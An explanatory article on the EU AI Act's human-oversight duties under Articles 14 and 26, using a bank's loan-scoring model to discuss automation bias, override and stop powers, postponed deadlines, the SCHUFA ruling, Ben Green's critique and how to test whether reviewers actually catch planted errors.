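OpenAI set its 30-minute limits voluntarily, but the European Union is making oversight of certain AI systems a legal duty under the AI Act. The strictest rules in this 2024 law cover "high-risk" systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or as safety components in regulated products. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the industry federation Leaseurope, notes that software that evaluates people's creditworthiness is also high-risk. A shop's refund agent normally wouldn't be high-risk.

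The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to organise the people who oversee them.

### What Article 14 requires

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applicants and recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer reviews each recommendation. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate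 and proportionate.

Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it for anomalies. The loan officers might need to know that the model learned mostly from salaried applicants and is less reliable for the self-employed. But some faults appear only across many cases. If the model starts to score everyone from one town too low, an officer who sees two of those applicants a month is unlikely to notice. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results collected over days or weeks.

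Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because an officer can pass a course on the bias and still accept a wrong score. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less of the bias. Practising on faulty recommendations is probably more useful than a warning.

Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools exist. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. Explanations don't always help. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some with a program's recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

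Point (d) is the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Polish advisers formally had this power, but some of their managers forbade them to use it. Reviewers may also hold back because they fear the consequences if they overrule the system and the system turns out to have been right.

Finally, point (e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For the bank, a safe state might mean that staff assess all new applications themselves. Stopping the model wouldn't help applicants the bank had already refused, so someone would also have to reverse those decisions.

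A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The second person adds less when the two make the same mistakes. If each stops 80% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they stop 96%. But if a tenth of the false matches are such close lookalikes that nobody spots them, two people who each stop 80% overall stop only 89% together. Requiring both to confirm a match also means that they reject more correct matches. If each wrongly rejects 5%, together they reject almost 10%.

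### What Article 26 adds for the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately. Deployers that use one of the listed sensitive systems to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

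Banks meet the general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the system's logs as part of the records that law already requires. Other deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short to evaluate loan decisions, because many borrowers default later than that.

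### When the duties begin

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both without changing their wording. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, which had been due on 2 August 2026
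- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, which include medical devices

Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there too. Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. The laws for each sector are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements.

Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider put a model on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the model's design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of that model, so a bank could start using an unchanged 2027 credit model in 2029 without either article applying. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

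The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff in developing AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Overseers must still be competent under a separate requirement, which a certificate from a general AI course may not satisfy.

### No limit on response time or errors

Articles 14 and 26 set no maximum response time, false positive rate or miss rate. The few numbers they contain concern other requirements. Two people must confirm a biometric match, logs must be kept for six months, and police who use biometric identification on recordings to search for a suspect have 48 hours to request authorisation. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, but that doesn't measure how many of its errors a reviewer would catch.

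The law could have required each provider to state a time limit and show that overseers can meet it. The limit should vary by system, since ten seconds may be enough for a driver but far too short for a radiologist.

European standards may eventually fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one that covers human oversight. The 2026 regulation cites delays in preparing standards as one reason for the postponement. It is still unclear whether the final standards will limit response times or errors. Any limit in a draft would not be binding, and even a finished standard is voluntary. Following it creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

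The Commission also has to issue guidelines on both articles. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guideline on Article 14. In the meantime, a bank can set limits based on its own time budgets and costs, and record its reasons.

### When a person's involvement counts

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. It presents these as working definitions, not legal interpretation. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

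The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on this kind of reliance in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. It argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, applicants'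 protection would have a gap, because the lender usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

EU data protection law allows such decisions only under certain exceptions, such as when they are necessary for a contract. In that case, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. The judgment means that a bank can't assume a decision counts as made by a person because an officer signed it, though it doesn't interpret Article 14 of the AI Act.

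The court gave no percentage for "strongly". A bank could measure its officers' reliance by giving them identical test applications with different scores. If 85% refuse an application with a low score and 10% refuse the same one with a high score, the score largely determines the outcome. This doesn't show that the officers are wrong, since an accurate score should influence them.

### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

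The EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and co-authors at the EU's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received an AI system's recommendations and others did not. One system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests before fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

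The result suggests that an employer can't buy a biased system and rely on staff to correct it. The employer wouldn't notice the bias from the override rate either, because the rate would be much the same for both systems. More authority is also unlikely to help reviewers who already consider the company's interest more important.

An officer who reads one application at a time may be unable to recognise discrimination. The bank can test for it by inventing pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and sending the two applications in each pair to different officers chosen at random. Suppose that in 200 pairs, the officers approve only the man 14 times and only the woman 4 times. If sex made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time, which is reason enough to investigate both the model and the officers.

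### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. His first premise is that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies assign to them. If that is right, requiring a reviewer gives false reassurance, and an agency can use the requirement to justify a flawed algorithm it should have rejected. The reviewer may then be blamed when something goes wrong.

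IBM's Watson for Oncology was a system that recommended cancer treatments. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, its suppliers relied on doctors to catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

Green would move the main check from the individual reviewer to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

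There is still a case for requiring human oversight. Approval before use can't anticipate every applicant's circumstances or every later fault, so someone has to be able to consider an applicant's unusual income and to stop the system when a fault appears. Article 14 also treats oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so a provider can't lawfully rely on a reviewer instead of making the system accurate.

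That last point answers Green only if authorities enforce the other requirements. His demand for evidence is compatible with the oversight duty and would improve it, because a bank would have to show that its reviewers catch errors before it could rely on those reviewers. The EDPS also supports combining human oversight with public evaluation and approval before use, and says some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should be rejected outright.

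### A bank that scores 100%

Suppose the bank defines its compliance score as the share of loan decisions logged with a trained, named reviewer. All 10,000 of last year's decisions were logged this way, so it scores 100%. It then plants 20 errors in the reviewers' queue, and the reviewers catch 2.

The catch rate is 10%. If the model made 300 wrong recommendations during the year, and they were as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers caught about 30 and missed about 270. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 1% to 32%. Even at the upper end, the reviewers miss about two-thirds of the errors. A test this small can show that oversight is very poor, but the bank would need more planted errors to show that it is good.

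The bank should report the catch rate separately and set a minimum for it, because averaging it into the compliance score can hide a low rate. If the catch rate is 10% and four other items, such as training and log retention, each score 100%, the average is still 82%.

It should also separate wrong approvals from wrong refusals. The bank learns of a wrong approval if the borrower defaults, but a wrong refusal stays hidden unless the applicant complains, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. If both errors the reviewers caught were wrong approvals, the reviewers protected the bank's money but no applicant's rights.

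A catch rate of 10% is strong evidence that the bank's reviewers lack the competence, information or time their role requires. It doesn't automatically put the bank in breach, because the law sets no minimum rate.

### What a checklist can verify

For some duties, a document or a setting is enough to show compliance. Others depend on what people do when the system is wrong.

| Duty | What a checklist can verify | What needs a performance test |
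|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | The instructions list known weaknesses | Whether reviewers notice planted faults, including gradual ones |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training covers the subject | How much a wrong recommendation changes their decisions |
| Interpret the output | The screen explains the score | Whether reviewers can say what sample scores mean |
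| Disregard or override the output | Reviewers have permission to do so | The share of planted errors they override |
| Stop the system | A stop procedure exists and someone is responsible for it | The time from a staged fault to a safe halt |
| Confirm biometric matches with two people | The log contains two names | Whether the pair rejects planted false matches |
| Assign competent, supported overseers | Certificates, job descriptions and staffing plans | The catch rate on busy days as well as quiet ones |
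| Suspend a risky system and report it | A procedure and current contact details exist | The time from discovery to suspension and notification in a drill |
| Keep logs and inform people | The logs and notices exist | Little, apart from checking that they are complete and readable |

Neither article explicitly requires a deployer to run these performance tests or publish the results. Johann Laux of the University of Oxford, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, would require organisations to disclose how their human oversight performs in empirical tests and whether the overseers themselves rely on AI.
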